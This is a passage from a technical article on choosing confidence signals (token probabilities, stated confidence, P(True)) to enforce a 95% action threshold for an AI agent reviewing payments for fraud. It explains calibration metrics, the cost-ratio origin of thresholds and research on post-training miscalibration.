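# Choosing a confidence signal for AI decision thresholds: token probabilities, repeated samples or stated numbers

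## What an action threshold requires of a confidence number

An action threshold is a cutoff that a probability must reach before an automated system acts. Spam filters and card-payment checks have relied on such cutoffs for decades. People who deploy language models now give them similar rules, such as "act only if you are at least 95% sure." A spam filter ordinarily outputs a number that can be compared with the cutoff, but a language model outputs text, so somebody has to choose among several possible confidence numbers, which often differ.

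Suppose a company uses a language model as an agent to review its payment records, so the model opens files, calls software tools and decides its own next steps. The company tells it to escalate a suspected fraud only if the probability of fraud is at least 95%. The agent finds a supplier whose invoices all fall just below the amount that requires a second manager's signature. This looks suspicious, but there are innocent explanations, so the agent has to judge whether the probability of fraud reaches 95%.

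A confidence signal is any number from a language model that someone reads as the probability that a claim or answer is right. The token probability is the probability the model gives to a token (a piece of text), here the word "fraud" where the verdict appears. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. The agreement score is the share of repeated runs on the same records that reach the same verdict. Stated confidence is a probability the model writes out when asked, such as "97%".

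### Where the 95% comes from

A cutoff of 95% sounds like a level of caution, but it is really a ratio of costs. Let C_false be the cost of escalating an innocent payment, C_missed the cost of letting a fraud pass, and p the probability that the payment is fraudulent. Escalating costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, because it does harm only when there was no fraud. Staying silent costs p × C_missed. Escalating is the cheaper course when

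(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If a false escalation costs 19 times as much as a missed fraud, the threshold for escalating is 19/20, or 0.95. Anyone who writes "95%" into an instruction is choosing that ratio, whether they realize it or not. A 99% threshold implies a ratio of 99 to 1. If a missed fraud instead cost 19 times as much as a false escalation, the right threshold would be 5%.

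The formula is standard. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to computer-security alerts. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which is about allocating donor kidneys, sets the cost of a false positive at 1 and the cost of a false negative at β, so the threshold is 1/(1 + β).

The formula is slightly different when the alternative to acting is human review, which costs the same whatever the truth is. For that case, Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, derives the threshold 1 − C_r/C_e, where C_r is the cost of a review and C_e is the cost of a wrong automatic action. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) uses costs of 0 for a correct routing, 1 for a human triage and 5 for a wrong routing, which gives a threshold of 0.80. In this literature "escalate" usually means the safe fallback of asking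 a person, but in the fraud example escalation is the risky act because it sets an accusation in motion.

### Telling the model the cutoff

One could hope to do without a confidence signal by giving the model the cutoff and leaving the comparison to it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose tests that work this way, with what they call explicit confidence targets. Each question carries an instruction to answer only above a confidence of t, together with the scoring: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model with probability p of being right can expect

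p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 9 at t = 0.9 and 19 at t = 0.95. (At t = 0.75 it is 3; the 2025 paper misprints it as 2.)

That 19 is the cost ratio from the fraud example. If silence scores 0 and the unit is one missed fraud, a correct escalation gains 1 and a false one loses 19, so the exam and the fraud rule are the same decision problem. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioral calibration for a model that answers and abstains as the target requires, without having to report a probability.

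The models that researchers have tested do this badly. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues put 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the scoring in the prompt. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than always answering "I don't know".

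Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found even less response, with the models still answering almost every question. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence fell below it. On a set of very hard expert questions at penalties of 10 and up, this raised every model's score. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the penalty. Applying the threshold in outside code corrected the decision rule but did not improve the confidence numbers, and no model scored above 0, the score for not answering.

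Training can somewhat improve how well a model follows a confidence target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of an earlier attempt to train one model on many targets to a detail of the training method. The method samples a group of answers to each question, scores them, and divides the differences in score by their spread. When a group contains only two kinds of outcome, such as right and wrong answers, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so a target of 0.9 trains the model no differently from a target of 0.5. The researchers removed the division and shrank the rewards at high targets so that the largest penalties would not swamp the rest. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their small model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about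 68% to 81%. The target did control the model's behavior, but accuracy at the 0.9 target still fell short of 90%. On this evidence, a company that wants a 95% rule enforced should use ordinary code outside the model to compare a confidence number with the threshold.

### Ten payments and five measures

Researchers judge confidence signals by a handful of measures, and a small invented example is enough to compute them all. In this example, an agent examines ten payments, and a signal gives the probability that each is fraudulent. Investigators later find out which ones were.

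| Payment | Signal | Fraud? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | yes | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.97 | yes | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.97 | yes | 0.0009 |
| 4 | 0.97 | no | 0.9409 |
| 5 | 0.50 | yes | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.50 | yes | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.50 | no | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.50 | no | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.10 | no | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | no | 0.01 |

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the frequency of the predicted event. In the usual example, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. In the table, the payments at 0.50 pass this test because two of the four are frauds, but those at 0.97 fail because only three of the four, or 75%, are. Calibration is a property of groups, as Brom stresses, and guarantees nothing about any single payment.

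Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes this in one number. It sorts the cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of cases in its bin. Here the gaps are 0.22, 0 and 0.10, so the ECE is (4 × 0.22 + 4 × 0 + 2 × 0.10)/10 = 0.108. The result depends on the choice of bins, and bins with few cases inflate it.

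The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the signal and the truth, counting fraud as 1 and no fraud as 0. Here it is 0.196, and payment 4 alone contributes nearly half of that. The score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by reporting the true probability.

AUROC measures discrimination, or how well a signal ranks true claims above false ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud has a higher value than a randomly chosen innocent payment, with a tie counting as half. Across the table's 25 such pairs, the total is 19.5 out of 25, so the AUROC is 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

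A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted cases (risk) against the share of cases accepted (coverage) as the cutoff falls. At a cutoff of 0.95, the agent accepts four of the ten claims and is wrong on one of them, so coverage is 40% and risk is 25%. At 0.50, coverage is 80% and risk is 37.5%. With no cutoff, coverage is 100% and risk is 50%. Papers often report the area under this curve (AURC).

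Under the 95% rule, the agent escalates payments 1 to 4. Its total loss is 21: 19 for escalating the one innocent payment and 2 for missing two frauds. An agent that never escalated would have missed all five frauds, for a loss of 5. Following the signal therefore produces about four times the loss of ignoring it, even though the signal's ECE would look good in a published paper. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) measured ECEs between 0.49 and 0.84 for the stated confidence of twelve models on short factual questions.

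### Why a threshold needs calibration and discrimination together

A signal that reported 0.50 for every payment would be perfectly calibrated on these ten, because half of them are frauds. Its ECE would be zero, compared with 0.108 for the original signal. But it would be useless, because its AUROC would be 0.5, it would never reach 0.95, and any cutoff below 0.50 would escalate all ten payments. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out that a predictor that always returns a model's overall accuracy has no calibration error and carries no information about any particular case. They add that a signal's calibration depends on the set of cases it is measured on. A signal that is well calibrated on a company's payments as a whole can be badly calibrated on the odd-looking ones, where calibration matters most.

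Good ranking is not enough either. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) notes that any transformation that keeps the values in order leaves the ranking intact. Such a transformation can still change which values pass a fixed threshold. For example, if the four values of 0.97 are lowered to 0.75, the rate at which those claims were true, the AUROC stays at 0.78 and the ECE falls to 0.02. No payment passes the cutoff any more, and the bill drops from 21 to 5.

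So recalibration made a harmful signal harmless but could do no more. To be useful at a 95% threshold, a signal must pick out a group of payments of which at least 95% are frauds, and relabelling its values cannot create such a group. Brom proves more generally that, whatever the threshold rule, accuracy among accepted cases is limited by how well the input determines the answer. Only more information, such as the supplier's bank details, or a coarser question can raise that limit.

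A confidence number must be well calibrated near the cutoff, and averages over the whole range can hide poor calibration there. The Behavioral Alignment Score, proposed by Wu and colleagues, averages the exam-style payoff over every possible threshold. A right answer with confidence s scores s, and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s). A wrong claim at 0.50 therefore loses 0.19, while payment 4, wrong at 0.97, loses 2.54. Wu and colleagues found that some models with similar ECE or AURC scored very differently because of rare errors made with high confidence, which is the range where a 95% rule acts.

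Some signals have hardly any usable values near the top of the scale. Brom studied "typed decision models", which return probabilities over a list of options that the caller supplies. One of them, Jev, rounds its output to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers put exactly 1.00 on one option. This bunching near 0 or 1 is called saturation. If two cases both score 1.00, neither a threshold nor recalibration can separate them.

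Checking calibration near a high cutoff also takes more data than one might expect. Brom calculates that, starting with no prior view of the accuracy, one needs at least 58 accepted cases with known outcomes and no errors to claim with 95% credibility that accepted cases are right at least 95% of the time. For 99% accuracy, the number is 298. Setting the threshold where the accuracy in a sample first reaches the target is not safe. In 190 evaluations, this shortcut missed the target 147 times, while a procedure with a statistical margin for error met it every time. A verified threshold also does not transfer well to other data. With a threshold set on English text, Jev met a 95% target in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

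Such a promise is also weaker than the cost rule. If 50 payments have a true probability of 0.99 and another 50 have 0.92, the average is 0.955, which satisfies a promise of 95% accuracy. But each of the second 50 falls below the threshold set by the costs, so escalating it loses money on average.

ECE and Brier scores can mislead when comparing models' confidence, because both also depend on accuracy. If two models attach 100% confidence to every answer, the more accurate one gets better scores even though their confidence behaviour is identical. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of two models often reverses after controlling for accuracy.

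### Sure of the verdict, or sure of the fraud

The payments table gave a probability for the claim "this payment is fraudulent". Most confidence signals instead give the probability that the model's own verdict is correct. For a yes/no question, if c is the confidence in the verdict, the probability of fraud is c when the verdict is "fraud" and 1 − c when it is "not fraud". An agent that reports "not fraud, 97%" is giving fraud a 3% probability. Code that reads only the 0.97 and compares it with a threshold of 0.95 will escalate a payment that the agent has cleared. With more than two possible verdicts this conversion doesn't work, because the remaining 1 − c is spread over several alternatives in unknown proportions.

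A confidence signal can be calibrated across all verdicts but badly overconfident on fraud verdicts. Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 payments and the signal always reports 97% confidence in the verdict. The agent clears 980 payments, 960 of them correctly, and calls 20 fraudulent, 10 of them correctly. The signal is perfectly calibrated overall, since 970 of the 1,000 verdicts are correct, but only half of the fraud verdicts are. Because fraud is rare, a calibration test on all verdicts mostly measures the easy clearances, so anyone who wants to use a signal for escalation has to check its calibration on the fraud verdicts separately.

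It is also worth checking whether a field called "confidence" contains a probability. Brom explains that Jev returns a rescaled value under that name. With two options, the value is 2c − 1, where c is the original probability, so a threshold of 0.95 requires a probability of 0.975.

All these measures require knowing whether each judgement was correct. Research on confidence signals uses questions with known answers, such as exam problems and short factual queries, and Wang and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own work. Fraud judgements are seldom as easy to check. Whether a run of invoices just under the limit was fraud can depend on what someone intended, and the company may settle the matter quietly or drop it. The known outcomes are also biased, because escalated payments are investigated while those the agent did not escalate may never be reviewed, which leaves missed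 frauds uncounted. A company that escalates a few cases a year could wait a long time for 58 with a known outcome. Until then, it has to rely on evidence about the signal from other kinds of questions.

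## The case for token probabilities

The token probability is the one confidence signal that a language model computes anyway, because it needs these probabilities to write. A model produces text one token at a time. At each position it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns those scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

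P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_i is the logit of token i. The software then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, or simply takes the likeliest one.

### From logits to a probability of fraud

Suppose the agent has read the supplier's invoices and is asked, "Is this payment fraudulent?" To keep the arithmetic short, we'll assume its vocabulary has only four tokens.

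| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 4 | 54.60 | 0.831 |
| likely | 2 | 7.39 | 0.112 |
| no | 1 | 2.72 | 0.041 |
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.015 |

The probability of "yes" is 0.831, so the payment falls short of the 95% threshold. (An interface would return the natural logarithm of this probability, called the logprob, which is −0.185.) But about 13% of the probability went to "likely" and "the", which do not answer a yes/no question. If the company permits only "yes" and "no", it can drop the other tokens and renormalize to get 0.831/(0.831 + 0.041) = 0.953. The payment now passes, although only the denominator has changed.

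With two permitted answers, the renormalized probability depends only on the difference between their logits:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no))).

The difference here is 3. A 95% threshold requires a difference of at least ln 19, or about 2.94.

The probability a model assigns to an answer of several tokens is the product of the token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36, so a long answer looks doubtful just because it is long. The usual remedy is the geometric mean, (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n), which is 0.95 in both cases.

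This length-normalized score is no longer the probability of any event, and it can hide uncertainty about the token that matters. If the token naming the culprit in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.5 and the other nine have a probability of 1, the product is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.93.

Calibration also depends on which tokens are scored. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models on school-level math problems. Scores averaged over the whole response, including the working, had lower calibration error than scores from the final answer alone. This is because answer tokens tend to have probabilities near 1 once the model has written out its working, even when the working is wrong.

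### Why the number might be honest

The case for token probabilities starts with pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is called log loss and, like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule. Suppose that in some context the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.95 has an average loss of 0.93. More generally, if the true frequency of "yes" is q and the model gives it probability p, the expected loss −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) is lowest at p = q. Over billions of predictions, minimizing this loss pushes the model's probabilities toward real frequencies, even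 though calibration is not an explicit training goal.

This argument is about words, and it applies less obviously to whole answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a reason why it might still apply. Suppose that when a model puts 70% on its most likely answer, counting every way of phrasing it, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from that answer in those cases. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

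The rest of their account is conjecture. It assumes that pretraining makes every easy improvement, and that the adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to give each answer. The experiments fit this conjecture well. In more than 650 evaluations, on models from 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to about 70 billion, nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, and the small ones were calibrated about as well as the large ones.

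Token probabilities require no generation beyond the original answer, and they vary continuously, so two suspicious payments seldom tie. A written "97%", by contrast, is more generated text and may follow conventions about how people write percentages. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) compared the two signals using a model that classified 200 short market commentaries into four states, such as "risk-on" and "unsure". Classifications from the model's phrase probabilities agreed with a manually audited reference 88.5% of the time, against 81.5% for the probabilities it printed. The phrase probabilities also had better log loss and Brier scores. The test covered one model and one kind of text, so it shows only that the printed number can lose information.

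The argument's weakness is that training with log loss teaches a model to match what people wrote next. On exam questions, that is usually the right answer. But someone who writes about a run of invoices just below the approval limit is probably doing so because the run turned out to be fraud, while innocent runs go unrecorded. A model perfectly calibrated to that text would overestimate the probability of fraud in a company's files. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect calibration only on kinds of question that the training data cover reasonably well, which may not include questions about a company's private payment records.

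### What post-training does to it

Developers almost always post-train a model before deploying it, teaching it to follow instructions and suit its users. In 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* compared the model before and after post-training on a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It plotted the probability the model gave to each of the options A to D against how often that option was right. The report described the pretrained model as "highly calibrated" and concluded that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

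Token probabilities are more reliable for some models than for others. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) examined medical licensing questions where the model gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96. GPT-4 was right on 93% of such questions, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on 55%. Under a rule to act only when the probability is at least 95%, GPT-4 would have come close to the intended accuracy, while GPT-3.5 would have been wrong in almost half the cases it acted on.

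Later work on open models confirmed the finding and separated two causes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured calibration error on MMLU for six models, each in a pretrained and a post-trained version. It tested the post-trained versions with and without their chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's message from the model's reply.

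| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained, no template | ECE, post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training added 13 percentage points of calibration error on average, and the template added nearly 3 more. The increase was smaller for the larger model in each family. Accuracy rose in every case, even though the models' confidence became less reliable.

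One explanation is that much of post-training no longer uses log loss. It rewards answers that people or automatic graders prefer, and rewarding the best answer does nothing to keep probability on the others. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model and found that the pretrained version and the version trained on example replies, which still uses log loss, were better calibrated than the version trained further on preferences between answers. But log loss does not always prevent overconfidence. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found it after training on example replies too. Label smoothing, which trains the model toward targets that leave a little probability on the other tokens, reduced the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

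In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the layer-by-layer computations of pretrained models and their post-trained versions. The computations stayed close together when both versions chose the same answer, and only the final confidence was inflated. When the answers differed, the computations split sharply at some intermediate layer. The first pattern is encouraging because a simple rescaling can undo the inflation.

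### Repairing it with a temperature

Temperature scaling is that rescaling. It divides every logit by one number T before the softmax:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Developers fit T on questions with known answers, usually by minimizing log loss, then keep it fixed. In the worked example, T = 1.5 shrinks the logit difference from 3 to 2, which lowers the probability of fraud from 0.953 to 0.881. Accuracy does not change because the same answer remains the most likely.

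Luo and colleagues report that one fitted number cut the ECE of the post-trained Llama 3.1 (8B) on MMLU from 10.8% to 1.5%. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that a single temperature beat more flexible methods, which learn a separate temperature for each position or a separate adjustment for each word. They argue that the flexible methods mainly adjust for filler words, which are frequent and carry no meaning.

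*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) points out that fitting the correction requires labelled data. If the model's pretrained version is available, its confidence is a reasonable target and can replace the labels. Luo and colleagues reduced the ECE to 2.9% this way. Ma and colleagues found that isotonic regression, which fits any rising curve from raw score to accuracy, often worked with as few as 50 labelled math problems. However, those corrections transferred unevenly to other problem sets and models, and a company would be transferring them from exam questions to payments.

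For a yes/no question, temperature scaling keeps the payments in the same order, so, like the recalibration of the ten payments, it cannot improve a poor ranking. Applying T = 1.5 with a cutoff of 0.95 has the same effect as leaving the probabilities alone and raising the cutoff to 0.988. This makes a deployed rule more cautious, which may help if the model is overconfident.

### "Fraud" and "embezzlement"

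The probabilities above are for individual words, but the company cares about whether a fraud took place. Suppose the agent may answer in its own words, and the next-token probabilities are 0.55 for "fraud", 0.25 for "embezzlement", 0.12 for "legitimate" and 0.08 for "unclear". The top word gets only 0.55, but the two words for wrongdoing add up to 0.80. A rephrased prompt could give "fraud" 0.30 and "embezzlement" 0.50. The total for wrongdoing would still be 0.80, but a rule based only on the top word's probability would use 0.50 instead of 0.55.

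Dixon's analysis centers on this. In his medical example, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" get probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt and 0.20 and 0.40 under another, but the total is 0.60 both times. He proposes declaring a list of states in advance and assigning each phrase to a state, or to a leftover category if it expresses none of them. He then adds up the probabilities within each state, renormalizes over the declared states, and reports the leftover separately. In the fraud example, this gives 0.80/0.92 = 0.87 if "unclear" counts as leftover.

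The leftover probability needs monitoring because renormalizing magnifies errors. In one of Dixon's calculations, errors totalling 0.03 in the phrase probabilities can change the result by up to 0.075 when the declared states cover 80% of the probability, and by up to 0.30 when they cover 20%. If an interface returns only the few most likely tokens, the probability of a phrase missing from that list is unknown rather than zero.

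Drawing up the map means deciding what the rule covers. Embezzlement is theft by someone the company trusted with its money, so if the agent's job is to catch dishonest suppliers, "embezzlement" may not belong with "fraud". Lamb and colleagues automate the grouping for factual questions by sampling several answers, using a second model to decide which ones mean the same, and adding up the length-normalized scores of those that do. That works for "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice", but a person needs to make legal distinctions.

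Even a correct sum needs a further correction before it can be used as a probability of the state. Dixon tested this with two small OpenAI models on simulated cases where he could compute the true probabilities of three states exactly. The spread of the raw word probabilities had almost no correlation with how uncertain the true answer was (about −0.001). After he fitted a correction on 240 cases, the correlation was 0.74, so the raw probabilities contained the information but could not be used directly. In a follow-up, *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026), Dixon specified in advance a test of whether the probabilities stayed stable when the prompt changed. The raw probabilities failed it, while probabilities corrected separately for each prompt passed the later stability checks.

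### The same answer after different text

A token's probability depends on all the text before it, including the instructions as well as the evidence. Kim and Kang (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They tested five open post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions (trivia, science, common misconceptions and MMLU), giving 20 combinations of roughly 700 to 1,150 questions each. Each model answered every question once, under a prompt that asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, stated confidence and grade fixed, placed the answer after different texts, and computed its length-normalized token score each time.

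| Text before the answer | Mean score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The question in the user's message, "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| The original prompt, "Guess:" opening the reply | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

With the bare question, the scores were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. After the original prompt they were fairly good, and the improvement appeared in all 20 combinations. A change of scale alone would have left the AUROC unchanged. The ECE column does not show the improvement because the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and always too high on average after the original prompt, by about the same amount.

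The choice of text also determined which signal performed better. The models' stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.702, did better than the token score read after the bare question but worse than the one read after the original prompt. Differences of this kind may partly explain why studies comparing the two signals have reached opposite conclusions.

Kim and Kang then changed the prompt one part at a time. Moving "Answer:" from the message to the reply had little effect. Most of the improvement came from an instruction to give only a short guess, which raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 without mentioning confidence. A model given a bare question probably tends to start with a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low score even when the model would almost always give the same answer in a sentence. This is the same effect as Dixon's leftover probability.

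The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, up to 72 billion parameters. In pretrained models it was weaker and went in both directions. It mostly disappeared when the models chose among lettered options. AUROC then changed by only 0.043 on average, although one model, Qwen3.5-9B, still showed large changes in calibration. The lettered-option result is the paper's most useful for the fraud rule, because a forced "yes" or "no" is more like a lettered option than a free answer.

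Forced choice still leaves the result dependent on context, though. In Dixon's simulated cases, which also used a fixed set of answers, the result stayed within a preset margin under ordinary paraphrasing 94% of the time for one model and 100% for the other. Those rates fell to 71% and 81% when the evidence was moved before the definitions of the states, with no change in content.

A calibration correction fitted in one context does not transfer to another. When Kim and Kang applied a calibration curve from one prompt to scores read under the other, the Brier score got worse in all 20 combinations. With isotonic regression, it rose by 0.12 to 0.15 from below 0.20. A threshold set on a model's own answers also fails for answers from other sources. Under the original prompt, the answer generated from that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average than the same model's answer from a different prompt,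 but the two scored almost the same after the bare question. An agent therefore needs a different cutoff for checking another agent's fraud verdict than for checking its own.

### What a rule-writer has to fix in advance

Kim and Kang advise reading the score under the prompt that produced the answer and setting the threshold there. For the payments agent, that means settling several things before the first live case:

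- The exact question and the permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no". "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are usually different tokens, so the rule has to say that their probabilities add up.
- All the text before the answer, including the instructions, the chat template and the order of the evidence. In the middle of an agent's run, this text differs for every payment. A separate call that lays out the evidence in the same way each time avoids that.
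- The denominator, and how much probability the permitted answers must cover before the number counts. In the worked example they covered 87%, and the choice of denominator decided whether the company accused a supplier.
- For verdicts longer than one token, which tokens enter the score and whether to multiply or average them.
- The temperature or other correction, fitted on payments with known outcomes under this prompt and this version of the model, and refitted when either changes.

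Kim and Kang did not test multi-turn conversations or models that reason before answering, so even a rule that fixes all this would need its own trial on real cases. The order of work also matters. Dixon compares changing the phrases after seeing the test errors to adjusting a laboratory scale after seeing the desired weight. A manager could quote 0.953 to support escalating the supplier or 0.831 to oppose it, and truthfully call either figure the model's probability.

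## The case for asking the model whether its answer is true

Getting P(True) takes two prompts. The model first answers a question in the usual way. A second prompt then shows it the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. Software reads the probabilities of the two possible replies and renormalizes them, as it would for "yes" and "no":

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")).

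Suppose the payments agent writes, "This supplier fraudulently split one order into six invoices to stay under the approval limit." The second prompt contains the records and that sentence. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.77 and "False" 0.03, P(True) is 0.77/(0.77 + 0.03) = 0.96, and the finding passes the 95% threshold.

Asking the model whether its answer is true adds little when the answer is just yes or no. Asking whether the claim "these records show fraud" is true is almost the same as asking whether the records show fraud and reading the probability of "yes". P(True) becomes a separate method when the answer is a sentence, a calculation or a report, because the token probability of a long answer depends on its length and phrasing.

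### The 2022 experiments

The method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic. It tested four pretrained models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, school math problems and programming. The second prompt offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", so the model could reply with one letter.

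The researchers had already found that large models were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions, but those questions only require a model to compare the given options. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. Models did better when they judged one proposed answer at a time. On a mix of correct and incorrect exam options, the largest model was overconfident at probabilities near 0 and 1, including around a 95% threshold, but otherwise well calibrated.

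The models were worse at judging their own answers. Without solved examples from the same task in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding twenty solved examples mostly fixed the calibration but improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones much less. Performance improved with model size in almost every case. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general, and this gap grew with model size, which the researchers read as a sign that checking improves faster than answering.

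Showing the model several of its own attempts also improved the scores, clearly on short-answer tasks but less on math solutions and code. In one example, the prompt asks who the third US president was, lists five sampled answers, two of them "Thomas Jefferson", and then asks whether "James Monroe" is true. A company could try something similar by listing rival explanations for the six invoices, such as six separate deliveries, before asking about fraud.

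### P(IK), a forecast made before any answer

The same paper introduced P(IK), short for "probability that I know". This is the model's estimate of how likely it is to answer a question correctly, made without seeing any particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model, using an extra output, to predict the share that were correct.

On trivia questions like those in its training, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. On missing-word puzzles it fell to 0.606, but adding such puzzles to the training data raised it to 0.853. P(IK) also responded to evidence in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added an encyclopedia article containing the answer. P(IK) partly measures how hard a question is. In a comparison of two models, each model's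 average P(IK) was only about 6 percentage points higher on questions that it alone could answer than on questions that only the other could.

The company could use P(IK) to identify files with too little evidence for the agent to judge. But it can't compare P(IK) with the 95% threshold, because a file that proves a payment innocent should also get a high P(IK).

### Why ask about the claim

The main argument for P(True) is that it measures confidence in a claim rather than in a particular wording. Kadavath and colleagues note that token probability is split between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", two wordings of the same answer. "Fraud" and "embezzlement" split it the same way. If the second prompt asks whether a stated finding is true, other wordings of that finding no longer take probability away from it. The company can also write the claim itself. If every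 check asks whether "these records show fraud" is true, the result is always a probability of fraud, and nobody has to convert confidence in a "not fraud" verdict into one.

Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. A proposed solution to an equation can be tested with one substitution, even if finding it took many steps. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare this to human memory, where a person who can't recall a name may still recognize that a suggested one is wrong. They had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge each answer with "Y" or "N".

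Their results suggest that the check uses information missing from the original token probabilities. Among the wrong answers, those probabilities did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48). When the model was then allowed to revise its answers, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always picked its most likely token, so the gain did not come from randomly sampling a better answer on the second try.

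The check also takes little compute. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) ask the model "Is this answer correct?" and have it generate a single token. They tested five open post-trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. On trivia, the probability of "Yes", divided by the total for "Yes" and "No", had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, this division raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.78.

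### When the check beats plain likelihood

A second call is worth making only if it improves on the probabilities from the first. Phalod (2026) tested this in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* with five small open models on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (hard school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Each model scored the text of every option and chose the one with the highest length-normalized score. It then judged that choice as "True" or "False".

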